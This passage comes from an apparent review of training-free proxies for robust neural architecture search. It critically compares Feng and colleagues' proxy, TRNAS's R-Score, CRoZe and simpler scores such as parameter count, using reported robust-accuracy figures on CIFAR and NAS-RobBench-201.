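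$$R = -\,e^{t \bar k}\, \left\| \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz^*) - \nabla_x L(x)}{h} \right\| ,$$

where $z^*$ and $h$ are again the direction and step size, as in AdvRush's penalty.

The change of sign is the weakest step. Feng and colleagues observed that the clean kernel score correlates negatively with robust accuracy, and attributed this to a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. In their derivation, one eigenvalue equals the negative of the other plus an adjustable margin, but such a margin can make almost any two numbers fit. The supposed conflict is also hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where networks rank almost identically on clean and robust accuracy.

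The sign change may work for a simpler reason. In the two-image example, the average entry is $(1+s)/2$, which falls as the smallest eigenvalue rises, so preferring a small average means preferring a large smallest eigenvalue, in line with the original theory. Whether this holds for real networks depends on how much their gradients differ in length.

The curvature term is doubtful too. AdvRush used $h = 1.5$, which stays within the range of a normal attack. Feng and colleagues used $h = 50$, which moves each pixel value by 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also report the same correlation with robust accuracy for every $h$ they tested from 0.5 to 5,000. The term therefore probably reflects the general size of the gradients more than the curvature around an image.

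To test the proxy, Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from the DARTS space. Kendall's tau between the proxy's scores and the networks' robustness was 0.33, which means the proxy ranked the more robust of two networks higher about two thirds of the time. This was the highest correlation among the eight proxies tested, which did not include parameter count or operation count.

These 223 networks come close to the random control that the published DARTS searches lack. But the one the proxy ranked first had only 42.93% accuracy under seven-step PGD, far below the figures for full searches. The networks' accuracies can't serve as a baseline for AdvRush or RACL, because either the networks were smaller or the training or attack differed.

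### The best run and the typical run

For their main result, Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random DARTS networks and trained the one with the highest score. It reached 85.60% clean accuracy, 52.75% under PGD-20 and 49.97% under AutoAttack. It nearly matches AdvRush's published results under both attacks, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points lower. Their main table does not include AdvRush.

Feng and colleagues report the best architecture, as is customary in this field. In two further runs, the robust proxy averaged 82.90% clean accuracy and 51.98% under PGD-20, while NASWOT, a proxy for clean accuracy, averaged 80.89% and 51.53%. The robust proxy was clearly ahead in clean accuracy in these runs, but its lead under attack was only 0.45 points, less than NASWOT's standard deviation of 0.89 points.

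A separate comparison with weight sharing is more favourable to the proxy. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained a DARTS supernet for 6.3 GPU days and spent another 2.2 evaluating candidates. The chosen network reached 50.79% accuracy under PGD-20, while the proxy's network reached 52.00% after a search that took 1/500 of the time. The comparison covers only one network per method, but the supernet's extra eight GPU days gave no visible advantage.

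Results on harder datasets are mixed. On CIFAR-100, Feng and colleagues report 29.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, 4.4 points more than any other network in their table. On Tiny-ImageNet, their network scored 15.72% under PGD-20, compared with 23.85% for RobNet-free.

Feng and colleagues also point out a weakness in their proxy. Most of the 100 networks it ranked highest in a sample of 1,000 had no skip connections in the normal cell, although such networks are often hard to train. Problems that appear only during training are hard to detect in an untrained network.

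### TRNAS: a score and a preference for small networks

*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines a different proxy, the R-Score, with an evolutionary search. The R-Score has two parts, both computed from the initial weights. Linear activation capability is meant to capture sensitivity to small perturbations near an image. Feature consistency, an idea borrowed from Lipschitz continuity, is meant to capture stability over a wider range.

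The search evolves a population of 50 networks for 20 generations, with 50 offspring in each. The R-Score is higher for convolutions than for pooling. Favouring convolutions adds parameters, so the selection of surviving candidates also takes compactness into account. The R-Score is also higher for separable convolutions than for dilated ones, and Mok and colleagues saw the same preference in their most robust cells.

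Yang and colleagues repeated the search 20 times, far more often than is usual in this field. The *TRNAS* supplement reports that the resulting networks averaged 85.94% clean accuracy, 52.96% accuracy under PGD-20 (with a standard deviation of 0.38 points) and 3.4 million parameters. This average is more trustworthy than a single best run, but its PGD-20 accuracy is only 0.2 points above that of Feng and colleagues' best network and 0.1 below AdvRush's published figure. TRNAS therefore roughly matches the earlier searches, with a search time of about half an hour.

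The supplement also times three proxies on the same machine. CRoZe took 2.04 seconds per network, the R-Score 2.42 and Feng and colleagues' proxy 4.66. This contradicts Feng and colleagues' claim that their proxy is much faster than CRoZe, a claim based on comparing a search of 1,000 networks with one of 5,000. CRoZe produced usable predictions for only 79.3% of the 223 DARTS networks, compared with 98.8% for Feng and colleagues' proxy and 100% for the R-Score.

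On Tiny-ImageNet, TRNAS reached 42.54% accuracy under FGSM but only 18.48% under PGD-20. RoBoT, a training-free search designed for clean accuracy, reached 18.17% under PGD-20 with two thirds as many parameters.

### Do robust proxies beat simpler scores?

Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023), in *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies*, tested how well 15 scores predict the adversarial robustness of all 6,466 networks in the NAS-Bench-201 space after ordinary training. Parameter count and operation count were among the best single predictors, along with NASWOT and a related score called jacov. All correlations weakened as the attacks became stronger.

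Combining the scores predicted accuracy much better than using a single score. Lukasik and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict accuracy from all 15 scores. On CIFAR-10 it explained 97% of the variation in clean accuracy and 65% of the variation in accuracy under PGD at a budget of 1/255. With only the most important score, it explained 84% of the variation in clean accuracy, but its predictions for PGD accuracy were worse than always predicting the average.

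The forest isn't training-free, however, because it learned from 80% of the networks, or about 5,170. Adversarially training that many at 1.84 GPU hours each would take nearly 400 GPU days, so the approach makes sense only if a much smaller sample is enough.

Measures designed for robustness can fail in the same way. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, computed the size of the Jacobian, as in DSRNA, and the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which AdvRush tries to keep small. Both correlated well with accuracy under weak attacks but not under strong ones. Parameter count is also far from enough to predict robustness, since networks with the same count ranged from 20% to 41% in mean accuracy under attack. As in Lukasik and colleagues' test, these networks had only ordinary training.

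Proxies also still struggle to beat parameter count at predicting clean accuracy. *CoRA-NAS* (September 2026) compares proxies under one protocol, both in spaces where networks differ in structure and in spaces where they differ in size. It concludes that no single proxy reliably beats parameter or operation count in both, and cites earlier evidence that SynFlow is essentially a smooth parameter counter. In Ha and colleagues' DARTS experiment, the network SynFlow chose was one of the largest and the least robust, so choosing large cells is a poor strategy there.

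The TRNAS supplement compares robust and clean proxies most directly, by running several searches on NAS-RobBench-201. SWAP is a recent proxy for clean accuracy.

| Search | Designed for | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | – | 79.6% | 48.1% |
| TRNAS | Robust accuracy | 79.6% | 48.1% |
| SWAP | Clean accuracy | 78.2% | 47.2% |
| Feng and colleagues' proxy | Robust accuracy | 77.9% | 47.0% |
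| CRoZe | Robust accuracy | 77.2% | 42.7% |

SWAP beat two of the three robust proxies. CRoZe's 42.7% may be a misprint, because its 51.4% under FGSM is close to the others' results and networks rank almost identically under the two attacks in this benchmark. With a corrected figure, CRoZe would probably still be slightly behind SWAP.

TRNAS found the best network in the space. In the best case, this took 30 evaluations to remove poor operations and 100 more during evolution. The supplement doesn't specify whether those 100 evaluations used the R-Score or the accuracies stored in the benchmark. If they used stored accuracies, the result is little evidence for the R-Score, since local search came within 0.1 points of the optimum with 150 such lookups. If they used the R-Score alone, the R-Score is the first proxy to identify the top of this space without any training, and ranking all 6,466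 networks by it would be an easy way to confirm this.
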